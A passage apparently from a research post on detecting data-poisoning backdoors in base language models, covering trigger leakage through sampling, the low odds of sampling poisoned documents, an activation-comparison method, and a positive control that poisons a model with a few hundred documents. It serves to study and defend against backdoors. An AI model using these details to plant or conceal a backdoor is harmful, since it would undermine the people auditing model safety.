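The lack of chat markers doesn't necessarily prevent leakage, because one 13-billion-parameter model leaked its trigger when given only the start-of-text marker. But the small share of poisoned documents is a problem here too. If a base model reproduced its training documents in proportion to their number, only about one scan in 800 would find a poisoned document among its 510 samples. For leakage to work reliably, the model would have to memorise the poison far more strongly than the rest of its data.

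The activation comparison by Haselhorst and colleagues doesn't depend on a fixed answer or on the share of poisoned data, so it may be the easiest to adapt. But it needs an independent clean model, because two base models trained on the same web pages could contain the same backdoor, and the comparison would then show no difference.

A user could test any of these methods by continuing a base model's pretraining on ordinary text mixed with a few hundred poisoned documents, then scanning the resulting model. In this positive control, the poisoned documents should be spread through a long training run, because examples from the end of training are probably easier to extract than examples from much earlier.
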